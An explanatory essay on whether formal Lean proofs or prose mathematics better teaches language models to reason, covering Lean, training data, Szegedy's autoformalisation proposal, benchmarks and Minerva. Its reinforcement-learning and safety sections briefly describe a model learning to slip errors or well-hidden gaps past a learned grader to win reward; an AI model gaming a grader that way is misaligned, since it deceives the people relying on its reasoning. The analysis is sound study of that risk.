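# Formal Proofs or Ordinary Mathematical Text: What Teaches Language Models to Reason?

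## Formal and prose proofs, and how models learn from them

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Nearly all the mathematics it learns from is prose from textbooks, papers, lecture notes and forum answers, whose writers argue in ordinary language mixed with symbols and leave routine steps to the reader. The rest is formal. A formal proof follows fixed rules at every step, so that a program can check it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) requires the check to go all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that a computer has to do it. The software that does this is called a *proof assistant*. Most current AI work uses one called Lean; Isabelle and Rocq are older alternatives. Hales's list of theorems with formal proofs includes the four-colour theorem,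 the Kepler conjecture and, since this year, Fermat's Last Theorem.

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language are usually called "informal proofs". In *Thinking Machines*, a survey of language models and mathematics, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025) suggest "prose proofs" instead, because "informal" makes them sound inferior, and a good prose proof can be perfectly rigorous.

Researchers disagree about which kind of text teaches a model to reason. Christian Szegedy argued in 2020 that sound reasoning needs formal mathematics, because only formal mathematics lets a machine tell a valid step from a merely plausible one. Others think ordinary prose is enough, provided that training rewards the right things. If formal training is necessary, someone has to translate a large part of mathematics into Lean or a similar language, which would be expensive. And since no proof assistant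 can check a diagnosis or a legal argument, a model's reliability in such fields would depend on how well the reasoning it learned from machine-checked material carries over.

The Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally. Training on formal proofs, ordinary mathematical text, or both could have produced these abilities, so they do not show which kind of training teaches models to reason.

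### The same proof in prose and in Lean

Here is a prose proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m. So a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is even.

Anyone with school algebra will accept this proof, but it leaves things out. A set of teaching notes, *sum of two evens is even*, comments on each sentence of the same argument. Two of its points are easy to miss. The proof needs two different letters, k and m, because a and b need not be the same number. It also needs k + m to be a whole number, which is true but missing from the proof above.

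The Lean version below deals with the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It adapts an example from *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's official textbook.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exists k + m
  rw [hk, hm]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

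The first line defines "even": n is even if there exists (∃) a k with n = 2k. The next two state the theorem, with `ha` and `hb` as names for the two assumptions. After `by` come five *tactics*, which are commands that change the *proof state*. The reference manual of Lean defines a proof state as an ordered list of goals, each of them a thing to prove together with the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic either fails or leaves a new list of goals, and an empty list means that the proof is complete. This is the state after each line:

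| Step | Assumptions in force | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | `a b : Nat`, `ha : IsEven a`, `hb : IsEven b` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` | `a b : Nat`, `hb : IsEven b`, `k : Nat`, `hk : a = 2 * k` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` | `a b k : Nat`, `hk : a = 2 * k`, `m : Nat`, `hm : b = 2 * m` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `exists k + m` | as before | `a + b = 2 * (k + m)` |
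| `rw [hk, hm]` | as before | `2 * k + 2 * m = 2 * (k + m)` |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | | no goals left |

Each `obtain` unpacks an assumption. If a is even, there is some k with a = 2k, so the tactic adds k and that equation to the list. The line `exists k + m` gives the number that shows a + b is even, which is the only idea in the proof. The `rw` ("rewrite") lines replace one side of an equation with the other. `Nat.mul_add` is the library's name for the distributive law, x(y + z) = xy + xz, which the prose proof used without comment. Once the two sides of the goal are identical, `rw` closes it. Lean checks the missing point, that k + m is a natural number, when it reads the expression, since the sum of two `Nat` values is also a `Nat`.

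The tactics build a complete logical object, the proof term, which a small program called the kernel checks. A faulty tactic should therefore cause at worst a confusing error message. Without the last line, Lean rejects the proof and shows the unproved equation in the error message.

### What each kind of text contains

Formal text states its assumptions and goal exactly, allows no gaps, and links each result to everything it depends on. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses compiler records to map Mathlib, Lean's main community-built library, and finds 8.4 million links among 308,129 definitions and theorems in February 2026. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Lean projects with mathematics papers and counts about 29.2 links per formal statement and 1.56 per prose statement.

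That gap is real but smaller than it looks. Kurgan and colleagues had to use a program to guess the prose links. A language model they used as a judge confirmed only 68% of the guesses in a sample, and it found thousands of links that the program had missed. Many of the Lean links reflect only routine technical steps. The second most cited item in Mathlib, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that a thing equals itself.

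Lean files used as training text leave out much of what makes formal proofs explicit. Li and colleagues found that 74.2% of the links never appear in the source code, because the compiler inserts them. The proof states in the table above are also missing. The file contains only five terse tactics, and Lean generates the states when it runs. A model that reads the raw file sees `exists k + m` and has to infer what was left to prove. Trainers who want the states have to run the code and record them.

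The biggest advantage of formal text is probably automatic checking. Given enough computing time, Lean can check any number of attempted proofs, including ones no human has seen. Prose has no comparable check, because somebody has to follow the argument.

The verdict covers the proof, though, and leaves open whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a neat example. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean compiles this without complaint. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 refutes it. The match between a formal statement and its prose original goes by the name of *faithfulness*, and no proof assistant can check it. In the Fermat case the slip does little harm, since nobody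 can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy is worse. If the definition above had read `∃ k, n = k`, every number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof of the theorem just as readily. (Lean itself is not infallible: Xena also mentions a soundness bug, which is a flaw that could let a false proof through.)

The Lean proof contains the line `exists k + m` but doesn't show how anyone would think of k + m. The choice is obvious here, but the corresponding line in a research proof may have taken a year to find. In prose, people explain why a definition is written the way it is, work through an example, compare two strategies, or admit on a forum that their first attempt failed and show where it went wrong. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, so lecture notes and question-and-answer sites are better sources for them. Many Mathlib entries include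 short explanatory notes, but these mostly describe results and seldom the search for a proof.

Prose also covers more mathematics. Mathlib's coverage is best in foundational and standard university material and becomes sparser closer to research. At the time of Xena's post in November 2026, just stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which did not yet have the necessary definitions.

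Prose is also shorter than formal proof. In the journal version of *Thinking Machines*, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) give estimates of 5 to 10 for the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of its prose original. They also argue that prose suits language models better because it resembles most of their training text, and because a small slip usually leaves a prose argument intelligible but invalidates an entire Lean proof. Their argument explains why formal proving lagged for years, but models now write Lean well, so it no longer holds as a claim about what they can learn.

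### How much of each there is

Mathlib has over two million lines, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). The number of results in it depends on what is counted. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems by 588 contributors. Kurgan and colleagues extracted about 351,000 items from Mathlib and 388,105 from 25 Lean projects. They also extracted 11.7 million theorem-like statements from mathematics papers on arXiv, about thirty times as many as from the 25 projects.

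Papers are only one part of the prose. Trainers measure text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, puts MathPile at 9.5 billion tokens, OpenWebMath at 14.7 billion, and the web pages in MegaMath at about 279 billion. The model's developers used about 344 billion tokens of mathematics in all. With its code and machine-written text included, MegaMath has 371 billion tokens, according to *DataOrchestra* (2026). Another collection, *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), holds 133 billion tokens from about 230 million web pages, even though mathematics makes up less than 1% of the web archive it was drawn from.

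If a line of Lean is roughly 15 to 25 tokens, Mathlib holds 30 to 50 million tokens, and the web part of MegaMath is several thousand times larger. This ratio probably overstates how much more mathematics the prose contains, because the web presumably explains the quadratic formula a great many times, while Mathlib states each result about once. Even after a large discount for repetition, formal text would be a tiny share of the text available for training.

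The amount of formal proof text is growing quickly. In November 2026 Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, at about 16 million lines, eight times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic's Claude had already written 13 million lines to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, code that Avigad and colleagues think probably has little lasting value. This new text is based on mathematics that people first wrote in prose, and models that could already prove theorems wrote most of it. It may well help to train later models, but it cannot explain how the present ones learned to reason.

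### How models learn, and where formal material enters

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model reads a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, the weights, to make the actual next token more probable. It minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where the sum runs over all positions t in the text. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so a wrong proof on a web page changes the weights by the same rule as a correct one.

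*Fine-tuning* applies nearly the same procedure to a smaller set of chosen examples, usually pairs of an input and a desired output. Asperti and colleagues give the example of a theorem statement paired with a correct Lean proof. The model learns to predict the output, and the quality of the examples limits what it can learn.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable, so no worked solution is needed. A *final-answer reward* compares the result at the end with a known answer. It is easy to compute, but it gives full credit to a right answer reached by a bad argument, and it cannot score proofs, which have no final answer to compare. A *learned grader*, a second model trained to judge prose solutions, can score whole arguments, but the first model may learn to produce errors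 that the grader misses. A proof assistant reliably catches errors in the proof itself, but it works only on formal text, and its usual pass-or-fail verdict gives no credit for an attempt that was nearly right. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Formal material can enter this process in four ways. First, the model may read formal proofs, such as the Lean proof of the even-number theorem, as text to imitate during pretraining or fine-tuning. Second, Lean may filter training data. For example, a model writes a thousand proofs of the theorem, and only those that pass Lean's check become training examples. Trainers can also filter prose solutions this way if they first translate each one into Lean (*autoformalisation*) and keep only the solutions whose translations pass. Third, the result of Lean's check can be the reward in reinforcement learning. Fourth, Lean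 may check a finished proof after training is over.

Checking a model's finished work doesn't change its weights, so the model learns nothing from it. Nor do its weights change when it runs Lean while working on a problem and uses the error messages to repair its proof, even if it calls Lean many times and finds a proof it would otherwise have missed. It is often unclear from news of "a proof checked in Lean" which of these happened, and a proof that a model first found in prose and then translated is little evidence for the value of formal training.

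### Two claims to keep apart

A model trained on Lean can be expected to get better at Lean, but its prose arguments might not improve. Improvement on one kind of task through training on another is called *transfer*. The case for using formal training to teach reasoning depends on transfer from formal to prose mathematics.

The *necessity claim* is that models cannot reach reliable mathematical reasoning without formal training. One clear counterexample would refute it, but whether a model counts as one depends on what "reliable" and "without" mean. High marks on problems with a numerical answer do not show reliable reasoning, because nobody checked the steps. Lean files are also in public code repositories, so almost any large model has probably read a few, and "without formal training", taken literally, might describe no large model. A fairer test is whether formal material played more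 than an incidental part in a model's training.

The weaker *usefulness claim* is that formal training improves reasoning more than the same effort spent on prose would. A single impressive system can't establish this. Establishing it requires training two identical copies of a model on equal budgets, one with formal material and the other with more or better prose, and then testing both on the same prose problems. The usefulness claim can be true even if the necessity claim is false, but people often cite evidence for one in support of the other.

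### Benchmarks

Four sets of test problems come up again and again in this field.

- MATH consists of school competition problems in prose, each with a short final answer. Asperti and colleagues report scores of around 97% on a 500-problem selection from it, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.
- AIME is a yearly American competition for strong high-school students, with 30 problems across its two papers and a whole number from 0 to 999 as each answer.
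- miniF2F has 488 problems, mostly at olympiad and school competition level, as formal statements to prove. Some of the original translations were wrong, and research groups made their own corrected versions, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.
- PutnamBench does the same for the Putnam competition, a much harder contest for undergraduates.

MATH and AIME normally measure only the final answer, while miniF2F and PutnamBench require a formal proof that passes the checker.

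Many results are reported as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. The value of k can be very large. Asperti and colleagues cite a pass@8192 above 80% on miniF2F for the Lean prover Kimina-Prover. In Lean, the checker can pick out a correct proof from the 8,192 attempts, so the user gets a proof whenever at least one attempt succeeds. With prose proofs, someone still has to find the correct one among the attempts, even when pass@k is high.

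## Szegedy's 2020 proposal to teach reasoning through autoformalisation

Christian Szegedy, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, proposed teaching machines general reasoning by having them translate the mathematical literature into a formal language and prove the translated statements. *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) presents this as a route to both artificial general intelligence and better mathematical software. A longer draft, Szegedy (2019), explains the argument step by step.

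### Why mathematics, and why a checker

Szegedy counts anything that people can specify precisely as mathematics. Verifying a computer chip and working out the consequences of a physical theory both involve drawing conclusions from exact premises by the rules of logic. Mathematics is also varied enough to test generality. A program that excelled only at geometry would be a specialist, but Szegedy expects that a program able to learn any branch of mathematics could cope with any science, once that science has been stated precisely. This condition matters because exact premises are rare in fields such as medicine and law, and the draft doesn't explain how the skill would carry over to them.

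In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) cite two later findings in support of Szegedy's proposal. Models that score well in mathematics also tend to score well in programming and other reasoning tasks, and a first stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone brought out habits of reasoning that carried over to other fields. Both findings are evidence for training on mathematics, but neither shows that the mathematics has to be formal.

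Szegedy wants a checker because it lets a model learn without human help. If a model writes an incorrect program from an English description, the description doesn't reveal the mistake, so people have to supply many correct examples. A proof assistant can check any number of proofs automatically. His precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and go by playing against itself, without studying human games. The only feedback it needed was the result of each game under the rules.

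A go program that plays against itself gets an endless supply of positions, which get harder as the program improves. But a prover has no opponent, so someone has to give it theorems to attempt. DeepHOL-Zero, which Szegedy and his colleagues had already built, learned to prove theorems without seeing any human proofs, but it still needed a large stock of ready-made statements.

### Why the problems have to come from prose

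A prover could in principle make up its own theorems, but Szegedy objects that nobody can tell it to look for interesting ones because nobody knows how to define them. The system might also develop definitions that no human could follow. People could instead write the statements by hand, but formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture alone took about 20 person-years. The remaining source is the existing literature, which is large and already selected for interest, but it needs a translator because it is almost entirely in prose.

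Szegedy's position is more cautious than the necessity claim. He calls autoformalisation the most promising path, and he allows that a purely formal system might work if someone found a good definition of "interesting". He compares a prover that gets its problems from prose with one that does without prose, but hardly considers a model that learns from prose and never uses a checker. That omission was understandable in 2019, when language models could barely do arithmetic, but this kind of model has since become the main rival to his proposal.

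### One turn of the loop

The simplest version of the system consists of a translator and a prover. Suppose a textbook contains the sentence "the sum of two even numbers is even" and the translator produces four candidate translations, written here with the Lean definition of `IsEven` from the previous section.

| Candidate | What the prover finds | Effect on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `IsEven a → IsEven (a + b)` | false for a = 2, b = 1 | none |
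| `IsEven a → IsEven b → IsEven a` | true, but trivial | none |
| `IsEven a → IsEven b → IsEven (a + b)` | true, with a short proof | a good example for both parts |
| `IsEven a → IsEven b → IsEven (a * b)` | true, with a short proof | a good example for the prover, a bad one for the translator |

The translator then trains on the surviving pairs of prose and formal statement, and the prover trains on the new proofs. In the next round, a better translator supplies more usable problems, and a better prover can fill larger gaps in textbook arguments. Szegedy therefore thinks it is easier to train one system to do both jobs than to train a system for either alone.

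The candidate in the last row of the table is true and no more trivial than the right one, but it is about products. If enough such pairs get through, the translator learns to mistranslate, and its next batch is worse. Szegedy lists this among four ways the loop could fail. The other three are that the first translator may be too weak to start the loop, that unprovable candidates may pile up until progress stops, and that the system may master one branch of mathematics and never reach the next.

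He suggests several filters. One discards a candidate if the prover can prove it without the earlier results the text relies on, since it is then probably too easy. Another translates the candidate back into prose and compares the result with the original, which should catch the product in the example above. Szegedy admits that filtering is among the weakest points of the proposal.

He also thought that direct translation would be too brittle, so he recommended a system that represents statements as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for statements with similar meanings. The translator takes an image of a page and predicts only the approximate embedding of the correct formal statement. A second model derives new theorems from ones already proved and is rewarded for getting close to the prediction. When a new theorem is close enough and isn't trivial, it becomes the translation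 of that page, and all the models train on the result. When the second model misses, the trainers can still use the attempt by treating the theorem it reached as the target. Every candidate translation is true because it was derived from proved theorems, but it may still be the wrong theorem.

Later researchers mostly built the kind of translator Szegedy had rejected, one that writes formal statements directly from text, which large language models turned out to be able to do. He had also favoured the family of proof assistants that includes Isabelle, and noted that Lean did not yet have a significant library. These changes don't affect his main argument, which depends on the feedback between translator and prover, not on how the translator works.

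### What he predicted

The draft predicts that machines will surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, by about 2029, and that the best chance of getting there is to build a superhuman mathematician first. The published version is more cautious, saying that autoformalisation "could enable" a human-level mathematical reasoning engine in that time, as quoted in the mathematician Michael Harris's essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*. Harris asks which humans Szegedy has in mind, and whether a machine could have come up with the Poincaré conjecture itself, as distinct from its proof. The question is fair, because the loop takes its problems from existing texts and has no part that learns to pose new ones. Szegedy seems to accept this, because he expects human mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to asking good questions.

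Szegedy's date now looks about right, or even late. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that a language model had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, and that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, saw the potential in it for the "supermathematician" of Szegedy's forecast. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). But Szegedy also predicted the method, so a model that became this good mainly by training on prose would support his date while weakening his argument for it.

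### The first large test

Szegedy was among the first researchers to try the loop with large language models. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, a few competition problems with their Isabelle translations and asked it to translate others. Nobody had trained Codex for the task. The largest library of Isabelle proofs was less than 0.18% of the size of Codex's training data, and almost no texts paired prose with Isabelle.

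The researchers inspected 150 translations by hand and found that 38 (25.3%) were perfect. In one impressive case, Codex correctly translated an Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. The translation assumes that such an f exists and sets a contradiction as the goal. The most common fault was failing to match an ordinary phrase with its formal counterpart. For a problem about a linear function, for example, Codex made up a term, `linear f`, that does not have that meaning in Isabelle.

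Translation in the other direction, from formal statements into English, was much easier. Codex translated 29 of 38 statements more or less correctly, though the researchers marked these more leniently. Researchers have since used this difference by having a model describe existing formal statements in prose, then training a translator to turn the prose back into the formal statements. This partly solves Szegedy's problem of the weak first translator.

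Wu and colleagues then tested whether the translations helped train a prover. Codex translated 3,908 problems from MATH, and 3,363 of the results were well-formed Isabelle. Thor, an existing prover, proved 782 of them. They trained Thor on those proofs, ran the search again, which produced 1,011 proofs, and then trained it a second time. Its success rate on the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after the first round and 35.2% after the second, a total gain of about 13 proofs.

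This is evidence that translated problems can improve a formal prover. It covers only half of Szegedy's loop, because Codex stayed fixed instead of learning from the prover's successes. The second round also added much less than the first. The researchers measured only Isabelle proofs, so the experiment does not show whether the prover became better at reasoning in prose.

### How much do wrong translations matter?

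The prover improved even though about three quarters of the translations in the sample had faults, probably because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still a valid proof. If Codex turns a sum into a product, the prover gets practice on products. Some mistakes give useless practice, such as a statement with contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Overall, though, a prover can tolerate a lot of unfaithful translation.

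Training a translator can't rely on the formal statement matching the prose, because that match is what the translator has to learn. A method that uses Lean to judge an argument written in prose can't rely on it either. If the translation changes the claim, a sound argument may lose its reward or an unsound one may earn it.

Even people make many such mistakes. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, found errors in 118 (31.8%) of the Lean 4 statements in ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises with formal versions. Min and colleagues report that people have found and fixed at least 58 errors among the 672 Lean statements in PutnamBench, or 8.6%. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) mentions a recent correction of five miniF2F theorems that were unprovable because of errors. All three are benchmarks, which get far more scrutiny than bulk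 training data.

Lean does catch some bad translations, since it rejects statements that misuse its syntax or library. Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each ProofNet exercise 50 times, threw out whatever Lean rejected, and chose the candidate most similar to the rest. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 45.1%, but more than half of the chosen statements were still wrong, even though all of them had passed Lean's check. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones surely translate better, but Lean can still accept a valid statement that mistranslates the exercise.

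To measure accuracy without reading every statement, Poiroux and colleagues built a checker called BEq+. It takes a candidate formal statement and a trusted formal version of the same exercise and tries to prove each from the other in Lean. Any two true theorems logically imply each other, so a strong enough prover could show that 1 + 1 = 2 is "equivalent" to Fermat's Last Theorem by proving both. BEq+ therefore allows only a short list of simple tactics, so that a proof of equivalence will normally succeed only if the two statements are close in content.

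The researchers tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 pairs that people had labelled as equivalent or not. Of the pairs BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were equivalent (its precision), and it recognised 48.3% of all the equivalent pairs (its recall). A stricter version with a single tactic made no false acceptances but recognised only 30.9% of the equivalent pairs. Some errors are hard to avoid with this design. For example, Min and colleagues point out that BEq+ can accept n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n as the same statement, because its tactics easily prove both.

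Low recall would be tolerable for training data. A trainer with plenty of candidates could discard half of the good ones and still have enough, though the remaining ones would lean towards statements that simple tactics can handle. The more serious obstacle is that BEq+ needs a trusted formal version to compare with. Benchmarks include one, but Szegedy's loop has to translate textbook pages that nobody has formalised.

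Newer work has raised doubts about the human labels as well. *SemantEq* (2026) reviewed the pairs labelled "equivalent" in ProofNetVerif's test set and changed 102 of them to "not equivalent". A person made every final decision, but 88 of the 102 were considered because the paper's own checker had failed to confirm them, so the revision may make that checker look better than it is. "Equivalent" also has no single meaning. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) judges equivalence by whether one prose sentence could faithfully describe both formal statements, so two statements can differ even if each follows from the other. Min and colleagues give the example of a definite integral whose value is exactly 1/4. Most readers would say that "this integral is positive" and "1/4 > 0" are different claims, but someone who can do the integral in their head may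 see no difference.

Szegedy has a different answer to the whole problem. He thinks a formal theory is shown to be right over time if people can derive everything that ought to be true from it and nothing more, according to the mathematician Alex Kontorovich in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), a record of the Lean community's conversations. This is plausible for definitions, because if a library defined "even" so loosely that 3 counted as even, somebody would soon derive an absurdity. It is much less convincing for a single exercise on which no other result depends, and bulk training data consists largely of such exercises.

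### The later case for formal training

By 2024 language models had become good at school mathematics through training on prose. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) argued that this progress would not extend to advanced mathematics, which has too few worked solutions to learn from. Its problems also usually ask for a proof, which a trainer can't score against an answer key. They contrasted the AIME, where almost all problems have a numerical answer, with the Millennium Prize Problems, none of which does. A proof assistant would address both difficulties, because it checks proofs and every proof it accepts can become a new training example.

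Their second point holds against final-answer rewards, but the alternatives include learned graders as well as proof assistants. Yang and colleagues left open whether models could learn to check prose proofs rigorously. Their first point is weaker than it looks, since a proof assistant supplies proofs but no new problems, which have to come from translation, with all the difficulties described above.

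Yang and colleagues call formal reasoning "indispensable" in their summary and "complementary" to prose in the body of the paper. They also report that pretraining on mathematical prose substantially improved GPT-f, an early formal prover. This is transfer from prose to formal proof, but Szegedy's argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction.

Min and colleagues, writing after general models had done well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in prose, respond to the view that prose is enough. They argue that formalisation catches errors and lets collaborators rely on each other's work without reading every line. These are good reasons to check finished proofs in Lean, but not to train models on them. Their other argument concerns what a model can achieve. They say that prose reasoning improves only by learning from data, which may run out, while formal reasoning can also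 improve by search, in which a machine tries a great many possible proofs and keeps whatever works.

This is too strong as stated, because people can also sample thousands of prose solutions and pick the best. The difference is how reliably they can identify a correct one. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 at a hard problem is correct, and that a learned grader accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a million attempts, it accepts 100 correct proofs and about 10,000 wrong ones, so 99% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. On an easy problem, where half of the attempts are correct, about 99% of the proofs it accepts would be correct. A proof assistant accepts practically no wrong proofs, so the proofs it accepts are as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones, provided that the formal statement is right.

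However, search contributes to training only when the trainers feed the proofs it finds back in, as Wu and colleagues did and as AlphaProof's developers later did on a far larger scale. Yang and colleagues note that the gains tend to shrink after the first few rounds, and they regard steady improvement as an unsolved problem. So the argument from search is good support for the usefulness of a checker on hard problems, but weaker support for the necessity claim.

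Min and colleagues mainly object to translating statements one at a time. A theorem often needs definitions that the formal library lacks, and somebody has to build those first. They say that no existing method attempts this for the foundations of a subject. Axiom Math's Lean version of the Stacks Project suggests that machines can now do much of this work, at least where a detailed text already exists.

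### The safety argument

Szegedy now also defends formal reasoning on safety grounds. According to TWIML AI's podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he contrasts current models' prose reasoning, which is open to "errors and subversion", with formal reasoning that a machine can verify. He expects verified material to serve as training data for models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

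Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, explains how this could help people supervise a system more capable than themselves. A proof may run to hundreds of pages while the theorem is one line. If Lean checks the proof, a person needs to check only the statement and the definitions behind it. Miranda adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, so the person has to understand the statement. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, applies the idea to software. He proposes that people use powerful models to write programs with proofs of correctness and then run the programs instead of the models. He reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, and 27% in Lean.

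These are arguments for demanding formal output. A model that had learned everything from prose could produce equally trustworthy proofs, provided it could write Lean. The argument for formal *training* is narrower. During training, a model may learn that a confident tone or a well-hidden gap earns a higher score from a learned grader, and the reward then teaches it to deceive. Rhetoric has no effect on Lean's kernel, but this is an advantage only for tasks that somebody can state formally. Miranda suspects that most of what people care about can be expressed this way, in principle even love. Nobody has yet formally defined what it means for an AI system to give honest advice, though, and a model that writes flawless Lean proofs could still mislead people in English.

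### Could a model skip the formal stage?

Some of the appeal of formal training comes from an analogy with human education. The mathematician Terence Tao has described three stages of learning mathematics. Students begin with intuition and examples, then learn to prove everything from definitions, and finally return to intuition, which they can now back up with a proof when needed. If models had to follow the same path, formal mathematics would be an obvious way to teach the second stage.

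There is little reason to think that language models need the same lessons as people. A model can read more papers than any person, and its developers can run thousands of copies at once. But people get much better feedback. A good teacher finds the line where an argument went wrong and explains the mistake, whereas reinforcement learning usually reduces the whole attempt to one number. Szegedy's argument doesn't rely on models learning like people, though. He wants formal mathematics for the feedback, and a learner without a teacher may have even more need of a reliable checker.

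A second doubt concerns the common assumption that checking a proof is easier than finding one. This is certainly true for a proof assistant but may not be for a language model, because the training text contains a great many proofs and very few examples of someone locating an error in one. Yang and colleagues likewise report mixed results from having models check their own work. If this is right, it is mainly a problem for training on prose, where a model has to do the checking. In Szegedy's system, an ordinary program checks the proofs and needs no training to do so.

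The doubt does apply to his translator, because a model or a person has to judge whether a translation is faithful. When Poiroux and colleagues increased a small open model's attempts at each exercise from one to a thousand, the share of exercises with at least one translation that BEq+ counted as correct rose from about 4% to about 41%. But their selection methods often failed to choose a correct translation when they had no trusted version to compare against.

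There was also a practical objection that the next general model might overtake any specialised formal system, since training on prose was still producing large gains in late 2024 and early 2025. That judgement has held up well. In December 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that prose methods had succeeded mostly on problems no harder than AIME. Sixteen months later, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that models, with varying amounts of human help, had solved more than half of the research problems in a challenge called First Proof.

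This progress is evidence against the prediction that prose methods would soon stall. It is weaker evidence about what formal training could add, because prose methods could keep improving and still be slower than formal training, which few people have tried at the same scale. Large developers already had strong models trained on prose and could improve them without first solving the translation problem, so they may have chosen prose methods as much for convenience as because they thought those methods teach reasoning better.

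## Pretraining on mathematical text: Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath

Between 2022 and 2024, three research groups took a finished language model and trained it further on a large body of mathematical text. This procedure, called *continued pretraining*, keeps the next-token objective and changes only the training text, so it is a fairly direct way to test what a model learns from a particular kind of text. These models have since been surpassed. The best of them answered about half of the MATH problems correctly on the first try, while Asperti and colleagues report that recent models score around 97% on a selection of those problems. But the three groups described their training text in detail, which developers of the leading commercial models rarely do.

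### Minerva

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, the first of the three models. Lewkowycz and colleagues started from three sizes of PaLM, a general language model from Google, and trained them on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text, 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from arXiv papers, plus a little general text. Yuhuai Wu, the first author of the autoformalisation experiment with Codex, also worked on Minerva, and Lewkowycz and colleagues thank Szegedy for helpful discussions, so the project was hardly a rival to Szegedy's.

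Their main innovation was to keep the formulas. Programs that extract text from web pages often throw away the mathematics along with the page's other markup. If such a program processed the prose proof about even numbers, a model might read: "Let and be even. Then and for some whole numbers and. So, which is even." Lewkowycz and colleagues collected pages whose source code contained formulas and recovered the formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use, or in a similar notation. This worked for about 80% of the pages.

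They did not test how much the formulas mattered. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested this in *MegaMath* by training a model with about a billion weights on mathematical web pages. Its average score on five mathematical benchmarks rose from 11.2% to 22.0% even when the extraction program dropped all formulas in the web's own `<math>` format, and to 23.8% when they first converted those formulas to LaTeX. The experiment probably understates the value of notation, because formulas typed as plain LaTeX would have survived in both versions.

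The extra training had a large effect on Minerva's MATH scores:

| Model size (weights) | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the last column, the model wrote 256 solutions to each problem (64 for the largest size), and the most common final answer counted as its response. Voting does not work for proofs, but it helps here because wrong solutions tend to end in many different answers, while correct ones end in the same answer.

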